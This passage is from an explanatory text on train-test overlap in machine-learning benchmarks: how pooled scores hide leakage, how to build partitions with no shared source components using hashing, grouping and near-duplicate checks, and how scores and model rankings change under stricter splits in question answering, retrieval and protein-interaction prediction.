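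Trivedi and colleagues kept the size of the training set and the proportions of two-, three- and four-step questions in the evaluation data the same, but the evaluation questions themselves differed. The procedure that makes the disjoint split discards overlapping questions, so the remaining ones could be harder or more varied for other reasons. Because the split removes shared questions, answers and paragraphs together, the results do not show how much each contributed.

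Another comparison by Trivedi and colleagues suggests that the 69.5 probably wasn't due to the questions being easier in general. They normally filter out questions that a model can answer while skipping a step. When they left this filter out but kept the disjoint split, the full model's score rose to 60.6 and the one-paragraph model's to 59.2, so the questions had become much easier, but the model without the question still scored only 8.6.

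### What a pooled score hides

A single score for the whole test set mixes records on which reuse can help with records on which it cannot. If a fraction p of the test records are seen records with respect to some component, then

pooled accuracy = p × (accuracy on seen records) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on unseen records).

If 80% of test records have components the model saw in training, and it is 90% accurate on those records and 50% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. That is a reasonable forecast if 80% of future records will also have familiar components. Someone who plans to use the model only on new laws should expect 50%.

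The same weights apply to gains in accuracy. A new method might raise accuracy on seen records from 90% to 95% but lower it on unseen records from 50% to 45%. Its pooled accuracy would be 85%, three points higher than the old method's, even though it does worse on unseen records. Macro-F1 is not a weighted average of the two groups' scores, because the precision and recall for each class depend on the counts from both groups together, but a large share of seen records can still dominate it.

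### When leaked queries change little

Overlap does not always raise scores this much. In *How Train–Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) deliberately added leaked queries to training data to test the effect of overlap. Many search models are trained on queries from MS MARCO and ORCAS, a related collection of search clicks, then tested on older collections of news articles. Fröbe and colleagues found that most test queries in three of these older collections, Robust04 and the 2017 and 2018 editions of TREC Common Core, had close matches in the training collections.

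The researchers compared three kinds of training set. One had no leaked queries, one included close matches from MS MARCO and ORCAS, and one included the actual test queries with their relevance judgements, to give an upper bound on the effect. They kept the number of leaked examples fixed at 1,000 for Robust04 and 200 for each Common Core test, while increasing the total from 1,000 to 128,000, so the leaked share for Robust04 fell from 100% to 0.8%. They trained five kinds of model on each set for one pass through the data, with five seeds.

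The table shows nDCG@10 scores for monoT5, the strongest of the five. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. Fröbe and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the training set size separately for each condition.

| Test collection | No leaked queries | Close matches | Actual test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.478 |
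| Common Core 2017 | 0.445 | 0.464 | 0.490 |
| Common Core 2018 | 0.417 | 0.448 | 0.445 |

Most of the differences across the five models were not statistically significant. Close matches lowered the scores of four of the five models on Robust04 and raised all five on Common Core 2018. Fröbe and colleagues suggest the age of the documents may explain this, since the Robust04 articles are much older than the web pages in MS MARCO.

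The effect also depended on how much other training data there was. With very small training sets, monoT5 ranked documents poorly and could not use the leaked queries. Its scores peaked at 16,000 or 32,000 examples, where leakage helped. The benefit then shrank as more unrelated examples diluted the leaked ones. Real training sets are much larger, so the leaked share is usually smaller than in the experiment.

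The models did remember something, since the gap in rank between leaked relevant documents and leaked irrelevant ones widened in every setting, mostly because the irrelevant documents moved down. For monoT5, the irrelevant documents fell by about two places, while the relevant ones rose by about 0.3. Even small effects could change a comparison between models. On Robust04, without leaked queries, the model KNRM scored 0.194 and another model, Duet, scored 0.201. With close matches in its training data, KNRM scored 0.214, which would have put it ahead of a Duet trained without them.

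The contrast with MuSiQue is partly due to what the training and test data shared. A close match from MS MARCO gave the model a familiar query, but the relevant document paired with it was a web page, not one of the news articles the model had to rank in the test. In MuSiQue's random split, a question, its answer and the paragraph containing that answer could recur together many times. A model can gain far more from this overlap than from a few hundred familiar queries it saw once.

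## How is a partition with no shared source documents built?

A short program can find the strict subset of an existing test set. Building a new split is harder because records with several components can link most of a dataset through shared source documents.

### Marking test records as seen or unseen

The first step is to choose the component, such as the law a rule cites, and decide how broadly to define it. Two rules that cite different articles of the same statute share a component if it is defined as the whole statute, but not if it is defined as a single article. Under the narrower definition, a model may still have learned something about the statute from its other articles.

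The next step is to normalise the text, which means removing differences that do not matter, such as capital letters and extra spaces. A hash function then turns the normalised text into a code of fixed length. Equal texts always get equal codes, and different texts almost never do. With MD5, a common function that produces 128-bit codes, the probability that any two of 5,000 different texts share a code by accident is about 4 × 10⁻³². The program collects the codes of all training components in a set and looks up the code of each test record in it:

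```
function key(text):
    return hash(normalise(text))

seen = empty set
for each record r in Train:
    add key(r.law) to seen

for each record t in Test:
    if key(t.law) is in seen:
        mark t as "seen"
    else:
        mark t as "unseen"
```

A lookup takes about the same time however large the set is, so the program reads each file once and never compares records pair by pair. Liu and Tan found 1,891 distinct codes for the higher laws in their training data. At 16 bytes each, these take up about 30 kilobytes.

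In the invented example, the eight training records cite three laws, the Noise, Market and Well Acts. Their made-up four-character codes form the set {a3f1, 7c20, e95b}, in that order. The program then marks the test records as follows.

| Test records | Law | Code | In the set? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, T2, T3 | Noise Act | a3f1 | yes | seen |
| T4 | Well Act | e95b | yes | seen |
| T5 | Tree Act | 4d08 | no | unseen |
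| T6 | Ferry Act | b672 | no | unseen |

The unseen records form the strict subset. If the function hashed the law together with the revision, the same program would return the tuple-new subset instead.

### Re-scoring, removal and regrouping

Of the ways to use these marks, re-scoring takes the least computation. Researchers take the predictions each model has already made, keep those for the unseen records, and compute the score again. This works long after the original experiment if someone saved the prediction for every record. Training again can be slow, especially with many seeds. Liu and Tan needed 11.8 hours on one graphics card to run 18 seeds with one of their two pretrained language models.

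Re-scoring uses the same trained models, so a change in training cannot explain a difference in scores between seen and unseen records. However, the two groups may differ in difficulty or in their mix of labels, which could explain it. The unseen subset may also be too small to use, as with the three or four TREC queries that shared no entity with the training data.

A second design keeps the test set whole and removes every training record that shares a component with it. In the invented example, this removes all five records under the Noise Act and the Well Act and leaves three, which all cite the Market Act. If a model trained on these three does worse, the cause may be the smaller training set rather than the missing overlap. To separate the two, researchers can train another model after removing five records at random. They also have to retrain the baseline, since the gain depends on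 both scores.

A regrouped split starts again from the pooled data. The 14 invented records fall into groups of six for the Noise Act, three each for the Market and Well Acts, and one each for the Tree and Ferry Acts. Only two test sets of six records keep every group whole. One contains just the Noise Act records, all of which are conflicts. The other contains the Market and Well Act records, which gives two conflicts among the six test records and seven among the eight training records. Neither resembles the pooled data, where 9 of the 14 records are conflicts.

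| Design | Test records in the example | Training records in the example | New training? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | 2 | 8 | no | small test set with a different mix |
| Removing training records | 6 | 3 | yes | less to learn from |
| Regrouped split | 6 | 8 | yes | new test set, so old scores no longer compare |

Regrouping works better when there are many small groups. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,833 pairs for moving databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL. In its original split, 72% of the test pairs had the same PostgreSQL reference (the target) as a training pair. For the new split, all pairs with the same target went into one group. A program shuffled the groups and assigned each to whichever of the training, validation and test sets was furthest below its planned size.

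The resulting sets contained 1,097, 362 and 374 pairs, close to the planned proportions of 60, 20 and 20%, and no target appeared in more than one set. The new test set was about as large as the old one but covered 118 targets instead of 236. It has about three pairs per target, so the pairs are not fully independent evidence.

### Chains of sharing

Grouping is easy when each record has only one relevant component. When records have several, sharing can form chains. If record A cites laws 1 and 2, record B cites laws 2 and 3, and record C cites laws 3 and 4, then A and C share no laws. But B must be on the same side as A because both cite law 2, and on the same side as C because both cite law 3, so all three stay together. A block is a set of records connected in this way.

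The usual method for finding blocks, union–find, starts with every record in its own group and merges two groups whenever a record in one shares a component with a record in the other. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), a study of plagiarism detection, used it on pairs of a suspicious document and a possible source, because the same document could occur in many pairs. The study built 20 splits from the resulting blocks. To keep the labels balanced, it sorted the blocks by their numbers of positive and negative pairs, then drew 20% of each kind for the test set.

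A few records can link otherwise separate groups into one large group. Suppose the invented data gains a rule that cites both the Noise Act and the Market Act. The new rule merges the groups of six and three into one group of 10 out of 15 records, counting the rule itself. A second new rule, citing the Market Act and the Well Act, enlarges that group to 14 out of 16. This leaves no useful split, but dropping the two new rules restores the original groups.

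*A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) measures this problem with the number of blocks, the share of records in the largest block, and the effective number of blocks

N_eff = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²),

where pⱼ is the share of records in block j. With blocks of equal size, N_eff is simply the number of blocks, and it approaches 1 as one block takes over. In the invented data, the two added rules reduce it from 3.5 to 1.3. The largest share sets a hard limit on what is possible, since a block with more than a third of the records cannot fit into any of three equal folds.

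*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* reports that grouping its pairs by both target and documentation family would have put 1,754 of the 1,833 in one block, which makes N_eff about 1.1. Grouping by target alone gave 664 blocks, the largest with 51 pairs, but 88 of the 113 documentation families in the new test set also occurred in training. The split therefore prevents a model from reusing a remembered target but does not remove similarity of topic between training and test pairs.

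When similarity rather than identity links the records, one can also lower the distance threshold so that fewer records are linked. *Critical Mass* (2026) examines splits of a molecule library that keep two molecules together if the distance between their structures is below a threshold. With a threshold of 10, one block held 95.5% of the library, so a split of 80, 10 and 10% was impossible. With a threshold of 5, the largest block held 26.5% and the split became possible.

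The looser rule allowed molecules at distances of 5 to 10 to be split between the training and held-out sets, and such a pair may differ only by one substitution on a ring. The median similarity of a held-out molecule to its closest training molecule was 0.427 with the stricter threshold, 0.566 with the looser one and 0.648 with a random split. But testing on the molecules outside the giant block would have introduced another bias, because their median mass differed from the block's by 122 daltons. With the looser split, the median masses of the training and held-out molecules differed by only 12 daltons.

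### Dropping the records in between

The remaining option is to drop the records that connect the blocks. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026) does this with a network of songs linked by sampling, the reuse of a piece of one recording in another. When the links were divided at random, 54% of the songs in the test set were also in the training or validation set. Much of the network formed one large block, which the researchers broke up by removing songs that sample several others. They note that this can make related blocks appear unconnected, so some leakage may remain.

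The amount of data lost depends on which components must be new. *A Unified View of Relational Deep Learning for Drug Pair Scoring* (Rozemberczki, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes several splits for data on drug pairs. One, which corresponds to a tuple-new test set, excludes from the test set any pair that occurs in training. It loses no records, because all records about a pair can go into the same set. Another, which corresponds to a strict test set, excludes every individual drug that occurs in training. Pairs that combine a training drug with a test drug then fit in neither set and must be dropped.

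Suppose each drug goes to the training side with probability 0.8 and to the test side with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A pair of different drugs is then usable for training with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and for testing with probability 0.2² = 0.04. The other 32% of pairs have one drug on each side and have to be discarded. A good algorithm is designed to place the drugs so that fewer pairs are split, or so that losing them does less harm.

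### The greedy procedure of MuSiQue

Trivedi and colleagues had to solve this problem for MuSiQue, where two questions overlap if they share a simple question, an answer to one or a supporting paragraph. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the size of the training set.
2. Search greedily for a subset of that size that overlaps as little as possible with the remaining questions. A greedy search takes the best available step each time and does not reconsider earlier ones.
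3. Make this subset the training set.
4. Delete every remaining question that still overlaps with it.
5. Divide what is left into development and test sets in a similar way.

Step 4 removes any remaining overlap with training, even if the greedy search did not find the best subset. A better search only reduces the number of deletions. Step 4 deletes questions only from the evaluation data, so the training set keeps its planned size while the evaluation data lose the questions with the most connections. Trivedi and colleagues aimed to minimise overlap between the development and test sets, not eliminate it.

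The final dataset has 19,938 training, 2,417 development and 2,459 test questions. Trivedi and colleagues kept the mix of sources for the simple questions similar across the three sets and controlled the proportions of two-, three- and four-step questions. Two-step questions make up 72% of the training set but only 52% of the test set, so a drop from training to test performance on this split partly reflects questions with more steps.

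### Splitting as an optimisation problem

Exact matching treats two components as either the same or unrelated. DataSAIL, the software of Joeres and colleagues, works with degrees of similarity instead. It assigns each data point x to a fold π(x), such as training or test, so as to minimise the total similarity between points in different folds:

L(π) = Σ sim(x, x′) · κ(x) · κ(x′), summed over all pairs with π(x) ≠ π(x′).

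Here κ is 1 if x is a single data point, or the number of points in the cluster if x is a cluster. If sim is 1 for two records that cite the same law and 0 otherwise, then L = 0 exactly when no law is cited on both sides of the split. For the original split of the invented example, L is 11 because the Noise Act has three records on each side, which makes nine pairs, and the Well Act adds two.

An older measure averages each test record's highest similarity to any training record. In the example, this gives 4/6, the share of seen records. Joeres and colleagues call this definition incomplete because it counts only the largest leak for each test record and leaves out the validation set. L is larger when a test record has many relatives in training, which matters if repetition makes a model more likely to memorise what is repeated.

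Putting everything in one fold would also make L zero, so DataSAIL adds constraints. Each fold must contain at least (1 − ε) times its planned share of the data. If the user supplies classes, each fold must also contain at least (1 − δ) times its planned share of every class. Joeres and colleagues recommend the second constraint when similarity is related to the label, because grouping similar points would otherwise produce folds with very different labels, as it did in the invented regrouping above.

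The optimisation problem is provably NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for solving every case exactly. The proof starts from the problem of dividing a network into equal parts while cutting as few links as possible, which is known to be hard. If sim is 1 for linked nodes and 0 otherwise, L counts the cut links, so a fast exact method for splitting data would also solve the network problem.

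DataSAIL therefore uses an approximation. It first groups the data points into a fixed number of clusters, then finds the best assignment of whole clusters to folds by integer linear programming. In this method, one variable records whether cluster x goes to fold i (1 if it does, 0 if not), and another, ζ, records whether clusters x and x′ are apart. For every fold i, the program requires

ζ(x, x′) ≥ ξ(x, i) − ξ(x′, i),

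where ξ is the first kind of variable. If the clusters are in different folds, the right-hand side equals 1 for one of these folds, which forces ζ to be 1. If they are together, it is always 0, and the minimisation sets ζ to 0.

Clustering makes the problem much smaller. One dataset in the study has 7,831 molecules, which form more than 30 million pairs, while 50 clusters form only 1,225. In a test on a set of molecules, about 50 clusters were enough to give good splits, and using more than 150 brought no improvement.

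For data with two kinds of component, such as drugs and proteins, DataSAIL clusters each kind separately. It then discards every record whose drug and protein are in different folds. The current objective does not penalise discarded records, and Joeres and colleagues suggest adding a penalty. The software handles at most two kinds of component, although the mathematical formulation allows more.

In *Addendum*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026) compared DataSAIL with splits published by the creators of several datasets. They scaled L so that lower values mean less leakage.

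| Dataset | Published split | DataSAIL |
|---|---|---|
| LP-PDBBind (proteins and drug-like molecules) | 0.4484 | 0.4277 |
| PLINDER (proteins and drug-like molecules) | 0.0678 | 0.0252 |
| PINDER (pairs of proteins) | 0.0068 | 0.0140 |
| "Gold standard" (pairs of human proteins) | 0.3642 | 0.0465 |

DataSAIL has an advantage in this comparison because it minimises L. The split published with LP-PDBBind instead limits the similarity of each pair, so no training protein may match more than 50% of the sequence of any protein outside the training set. A low L does not guarantee such a limit, because L sums over millions of pairs and one nearly identical pair adds little to it. A limit on the closest match is more relevant than L to whether a model has seen a particular source document.

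### Where exact hashing fails

Hashes don't measure how similar two texts are. One extra space or a corrected misprint produces an entirely different hash. Normalisation can remove the extra space, but it doesn't help with the misprint or with an amended law in which the legislature changed one figure. The program would mark a test record that cites the amended version as unseen, even if the model had trained on everything in that law except the changed figure.

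Normalising too much can make different laws look the same. For example, removing all digits would make an act that caps fines at 500 identical to one that caps them at 700. This shrinks the strict subset unnecessarily but does not add familiar laws to it. Normalising too little does add them, so it is the more serious error for a test of memorisation.

A less obvious failure occurs when one record cites several laws. Some datasets store these as a list, and a program may join the list into one string before hashing it, as Liu and Tan's did. Consider two further test records in the invented example, where the Canal Act is a law that no training record cites:

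| Test record | Laws cited | Code of the joined string | Marked by joined string | Laws seen in training | Marked by separate laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T7 | Noise Act, Market Act | 91be | unseen | both | seen |
| T8 | Noise Act, Canal Act | 2f6d | unseen | Noise Act | seen |

No training record cites exactly these combinations, so neither joined code is in the training set. But three training records cite the Noise Act and three others cite the Market Act, so a model tested on T7 could use what it stored about either law. The joined string represents a tuple, so records whose string is absent from the training set are tuple-new, not strict. The order of the laws can also matter, since "Market Act, Noise Act" would get another code. Sorting the list fixes the order but doesn't remove the overlap in individual laws.

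The remedy is to hash each law separately. Let K(r) be the set of codes for all the laws that record r cites, and K(Train) the set of all such codes in training. A test record is then strict only if

K(r) ∩ K(Train) = ∅,

which means that none of its laws was seen. In the program, the first loop adds a code for every law of a training record, and the second marks a test record as unseen only if it finds none of the record's codes in the set.

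As with any tuple, every strict record is also new under the joined string. If both checks use the same texts, a joined hash can therefore make the strict subset too large but never too small.

### Near-duplicates

To find amended or badly copied texts, one can compare short runs of words, called shingles. If A and B are the sets of five-word shingles in two texts, there are two common measures of their overlap:

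Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Jaccard similarity and containment can differ greatly when the texts have different lengths. If a text with 100 shingles is reprinted whole inside one with 1,000, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1, but the containment of the short text in the long one is 1. Containment is the better measure of exposure, because a model trained on the long text was also trained on all of the short one.

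Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, used containment to check a corpus of about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. Kocur had already used MinHash with a threshold of 0.8 to remove duplicates, which made up 418 of the 298,102 documents. MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity from small samples of hashed shingles, which avoids comparing every pair of documents in full. Kocur then held out 1% of the documents from each source and measured what share of each held-out document's shingles occurred anywhere in the training data.

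Of the 2,944 held-out documents, 51 were at least 90% contained in the training data, with a maximum of 99.8%. These included newspaper issues that a library had catalogued under two neighbouring identifiers, and a book that two libraries had scanned. The duplicate newspapers had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just below the threshold.

MinHash can also miss pairs above the threshold. Kocur's version compares eight bands of eight values each and flags a pair as a candidate if all the values in at least one band match. For two documents with Jaccard similarity J, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − J⁸)⁸, which is 0.77 at J = 0.8 and 0.99 at J = 0.9. It would therefore miss nearly a quarter of the pairs exactly at the threshold of 0.8.

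Kocur moved every held-out document with a containment of at least 0.5 back to the training side. This added text to the training data, which could raise the containment of the remaining held-out documents, so Kocur measured again. The highest containment fell from 0.998 to 0.896 and then to 0.495, where the process stopped. Kocur moved 180 documents in total, about 6% of the original held-out set, leaving 2,764.

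This check still allows a held-out document to have almost half its shingles in training. It also misses some copies. Kocur points out that a clean transcription of a book and a machine-read scan of it in old spelling may share few five-word runs.

One changed word alters up to five shingles, which can be most of the shingles in a short text. For example, a ten-word provision has six shingles, and changing its fifth word alters five of them. The containment of the amended provision in the old one is then only 1/6, although nine of its ten words are the same. For short legal provisions, shorter shingles or a count of changed words would work better than Kocur's settings.

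### Matching under several keys

Even a good text comparison can miss two records that present the same task in different words. To catch more of these pairs, one can use several keys and exclude a test record if it matches a training record under any of them. With keys k₁ to kₘ, the remaining test records are New(k₁) ∩ New(k₂) ∩ … ∩ New(kₘ). Each added key can only make this set smaller, so adding keys without a reason may leave very few test records.

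*FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to software agents that carry out tasks on websites and can look up records of earlier tasks. It used three keys: the task's identifier, the annotated instance, and the instruction template with its slots (the parts that vary from task to task) normalised. For example, if the product name is a slot, requests for the prices of two different products have the same template, although they would count as unrelated by identifier alone.

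Zhang and colleagues applied the rule twice. When building the training data, they dropped every recorded task that matched an evaluation task or a task in the memory bank, leaving 23,438 tasks. When the agent searched the bank for helpful examples, they also excluded any that matched its current task. This second filter is necessary because a system with a searchable memory can retrieve an old answer during the test even if it never trained on it. Its "seen" set therefore has to include the memory as well as the training data.

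### What to report about the partition

Readers need enough detail to rebuild the partition and to judge what it leaves in. A report that re-scores the invented example by law could include the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | whole act cited by the rule |
| Key | MD5 of the act's text after lower-casing and removing extra spaces; each act hashed separately |
| Data searched for matches | training records R1 to R8; no check of earlier training on web text |
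| Records kept | 2 of 6 test records, citing 2 acts |
| Labels kept | 1 conflict and 1 no conflict, compared with 5 and 1 in the full test set |
| Records dropped | 4 test records, no training records |
| Near-duplicates | no check |
| Other components | no check for shared towns |

Researchers should state whether each count refers to keys or to records. Liu and Tan's training and test sets share 387 distinct tuples, but these affect 452 test records because some tuples occur in several records. For a regrouped split, researchers should also report the size of the largest block and the rule for assigning blocks, including the seed if the assignment is random. If they chose the partition after seeing the main results, they should say so, since another choice of key might have given a different answer.

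Automatic checks can catch mistakes that would not be visible in a written description. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* checks each pair of the training, validation and test sets for shared target identifiers and identical target texts. The original split fails all six checks, and the regrouped one passes them. *Beyond Representational Similarity* records the number of shared suspicious files, source files and blocks for each of its 20 splits, all of which are zero. Kocur published the complete lists of document identifiers on both sides, so others can repeat the comparison with a different key.

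## What happens to results when the stricter partition is used?

A stricter partition removes one way of getting test records right, so one might expect every score to fall. In practice some scores collapse, others hardly move, and a few rise. Gains are harder still to predict, because each depends on two scores:

change in gain = change in the method's score − change in the baseline's score.

If a method loses 10 points on the stricter partition and its baseline loses 15, the method's gain over the baseline grows by 5 points, although both score lower. If both lose 10 points, the gain stays the same, even though overlap had inflated both scores.

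### Scores that fall in steps

Proteins carry out many of their functions by interacting with one another. Experiments that detect these interactions are slow and often wrong, so researchers train models that use the amino-acid sequences of two proteins to predict whether they interact. Each record is a pair of proteins, and the same protein can appear in more than one record.

In *Flaws in evaluation schemes for pair-input computational predictions* (2012), Park and Marcotte divided test pairs into three classes. In C1, both proteins also occur in training, but in other pairs. In C2, only one of them does, and in C3, the strictest class, neither does.

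*SPRINT* (Li and Ilie, 2017) reports that Park and Marcotte's human data contain 24,718 known interactions. Park and Marcotte removed similar proteins until no two shared 40% or more of their sequence, and drew the non-interacting pairs at random from pairs with no known interaction. They made 40 splits, each with one training set and a separate test set for every class.

*Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* (Ding, Tang and Guo, 2016) lists results on these data for seven earlier methods and its own. The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen interacting pair higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

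| Method | Ordinary cross-validation | C1: both proteins seen | C2: one seen | C3: neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise kernel | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Mutual information (Ding's method) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Signature products (Martin's method) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PIPE2 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Method first made for protein–RNA pairs | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

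Cross-validation, which splits the pairs at random several times, gives almost the same scores as C1. With a random split, nearly every test protein also appears in training. The pairwise kernel's score falls by 0.25 when one protein is absent from training, and by only another 0.02 when both are. The last method's score hardly falls, but it was already barely better than chance.

The ranking of the methods changes too. The pairwise kernel leads PIPE2 by 0.08 on C1 and trails it by 0.04 on C2. On C3 it trails by 0.01, which is less than the variation between splits.

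How much this matters depends on which pairs people want to predict. In HIPPIE, a large database of human protein interactions, 19.2% of pairs belonged to C1, 49.2% to C2 and 31.6% to C3. Weighting the AUROCs by these shares gives about 0.64 for the pairwise kernel and 0.65 for PIPE2, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 in cross-validation. The weighted figures are rough, because a true overall AUROC would also compare pairs across C1, C2 and C3. Park and Marcotte concluded that researchers should not expect cross-validation results to generalise to the full population of pairs.

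Part of the fall occurs because models can learn which proteins interact often. A protein with many known interactions appears mostly in interacting pairs, since the non-interacting pairs are random. A model can therefore give a high score to any pair that includes this protein, just as it could answer "conflict" for any rule under the Noise Act. Park and Marcotte also built a version of the data meant to suppress this kind of learning. Ding and colleagues report that the pairwise kernel scored 0.60 on C1, 0.60 on C2 and 0.57 on C3 with this version, a drop of 0.25 for familiar proteins and 0.01 for new ones. Most of its advantage on C1 seems to have come from how often each protein interacts, not from anything about the particular pair. Signature products still fell from 0.65 on C1 to 0.57 on C3, so this bias may not explain the whole fall.

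Li and Ilie repeated the comparison on a larger scale with SPRINT, their own method. SPRINT gives a pair of proteins a high score if segments of their sequences resemble segments of two proteins known to interact. Li and Ilie tested it against Ding's method, Martin's method and PIPE2 on Park and Marcotte's human data and on six more datasets they built in the same way from other sources. Averaged over all seven datasets, Ding's method had the largest area under the curve on C1, but SPRINT had the largest on C2 and C3.

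PIPE2 again lost less performance than Ding's method between C1 and C3. Li and Ilie also compared the methods at thresholds that allow few false positives. Ding's method beat PIPE2 there in an unweighted average of the three classes, but PIPE2 was slightly ahead when each class was weighted by its share of the population. Neither SPRINT nor PIPE2 learns from non-interacting pairs, which may make them less prone to the shortcut. Li and Ilie chose SPRINT's settings on Park and Marcotte's data, so the six other datasets are a fairer test of SPRINT.

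### New combinations can be harder than new entities

In the protein data, scores fall as more of the record becomes new. In question answering, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* that whether new entities are harder than new combinations of familiar ones depends on the model.

They split each question into parts: the question word, the verb, any entities with a Wikipedia page, and the remaining phrases. Let S(q) be the set of parts of question q. A test question is a new combination if its parts all occur somewhere in training,

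S(q) ⊆ S(q₁) ∪ S(q₂) ∪ … ∪ S(qₖ),

but no single training question contains them all. A new-entity question names at least one entity that no training question mentions. Software made a first selection, and four annotators checked it against the most similar training questions. For Natural Questions this left 837 repeated questions, 1,105 new combinations and 597 new-entity questions. For TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues worked from a sample of 2,000 test questions and ended up with 475 new combinations and 456 new-entity questions.

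The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Natural Questions: repeated | New combination | New entity | TriviaQA: new combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 | 58.1 | 66.2 |
| RAG | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| DPR reader | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| RePAQ | 78.6 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 38.4 |
| T5-11B | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 | – | – |
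| BART | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 |

RAG and the DPR reader, like FiD, answer from retrieved Wikipedia passages, while T5-11B and BART use no retrieval. RePAQ finds the most similar question in a store of 65 million automatically generated question-answer pairs and returns that question's answer.

On Natural Questions, every model that used retrieval did better on new entities than on new combinations, while the two models without retrieval did worse on new entities. FiD's difference of 7.7 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 13 points, and BART's difference of 2.5 points in the other direction has an interval of about 0.5 to 4.5, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The pattern was less consistent on TriviaQA, where RePAQ did worse on new entities and RAG did about equally well on both.

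BART and T5 don't use retrieval, so if an entity never came up in the training questions, they have only their earlier training on general text to rely on. More than half of T5's answers to the new-entity questions also occurred as answers in training. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that such models often fall back on the answers to superficially similar questions.

The answer appeared in FiD's top 20 passages for 74.7% of new combinations and 75.4% of new-entity questions, compared with 89.5% of repeated ones. The difference in FiD's results must therefore arise mostly when the model picks an answer from the passages, rather than when it retrieves them.

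Liu and colleagues found that FiD did worse on new combinations when the entity was common in training. Many of these questions were about countries, for which a search returns many passages with plausible wrong answers. When the question was how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD output 2.2 million, which was the number of farms. The correct answer, 3.2 million, was in another passage from the same article. Some questions about common entities are also ambiguous, for example because the answer changes from year to year.

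Liu and colleagues replaced the new entity in each of 100 questions with one from training, in both the question and the passages. FiD gave the same answer 73 times, and faulty replacements caused some of the other cases. An unfamiliar name thus causes little difficulty when the passages supply the context.

New-entity questions may still overlap with the training data, since their other parts may be familiar and the answer may have occurred in training. The lower score on new combinations probably reflects the kind of question people ask about well-known entities. It does not mean that familiarity with an entity does harm, because the two sets contain different questions.

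The gap between models with and without retrieval also depends heavily on the subset. FiD beat BART by only 2.5 points on repeated questions, but by 34.1 on new combinations and 44.4 on new entities. It trailed T5-11B by 2.6 points on repeated questions but led it by 35.2 on new entities. FiD also scored lower on both new subsets than on repeated questions, and its advantage grew only because the baselines' scores dropped more.

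### Rankings of retrievers change

Very few of the TREC queries examined earlier were free of overlap, so Zhan and colleagues changed the training data instead of the test set. They used an embedding model to decide which training queries resembled which test queries.

Zhan and colleagues' first method, ReSTrain, keeps the 97 TREC queries as the test set and builds two training sets of the same size. One contains the training queries closest to each test query. They drew the other from the queries left after removing the closest ones. They trained every model once on each set.

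ReSTrain doesn't work well for a large test set, because the test queries cover so many topics that few dissimilar training queries remain. Zhan and colleagues used a second method, ReSTTest, for the 6,980 development queries of MS MARCO. ReSTTest sorts the training and test queries into five clusters, trains on four of them, and scores the model separately on test queries from those four clusters and from the fifth. After five rounds, every test query has been in the omitted cluster once.

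Both methods score the same test queries with and without similar queries in the training data, so a difference in difficulty between seen and unseen records cannot explain the results. That explanation is hard to rule out when re-scoring. The design is also closer than re-scoring to the subtraction that defines counterfactual memorisation, but it removes a whole group of similar queries at once, so a model may lose knowledge of the topic along with any stored answers.

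The models differ in how they compare a query with a passage. A reranker reads the two together and reorders the top 1,000 BM25 results. ColBERT computes a vector for each word and compares the query's vectors with the passage's. A dense retriever computes one vector per text, and SPLADE turns each text into a list of weights for the words in the model's vocabulary. The table shows nDCG@10 on the TREC queries for the smallest and largest training sets.

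| Model | 14,000 similar queries | 14,000 dissimilar | 200,000 similar | 200,000 dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.679 | 0.645 | 0.709 | 0.705 |
| ColBERT | 0.597 | 0.585 | 0.676 | 0.661 |
| Dense retriever | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.664 | 0.591 |
| SPLADE | 0.596 | 0.488 | 0.637 | 0.607 |

The dense retriever and SPLADE, which process the query and the passage separately until the final comparison, lost the most. The dense retriever was 0.020 ahead of ColBERT when trained on 14,000 queries similar to the test queries, but 0.056 behind when trained on 14,000 dissimilar ones. BM25, which has only a few settings to tune, went from 0.485 to 0.490, and SPLADE's lead of 0.111 over it disappeared.

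SPLADE regained the whole lead with 200,000 dissimilar queries. The two conditions are also less distinct at that size, because collecting 200,000 "similar" queries for 97 test queries requires at least 2,000 for each, and many of them cannot be very similar.

ReSTTest gave a similar ranking of losses on MS MARCO, although ColBERT lost more there. MRR@10 fell by 6% for the reranker, 9% for ColBERT, 12% for the dense retriever and 13% for SPLADE. MRR@10 is the average across queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, counting 0 if none is in the top ten.

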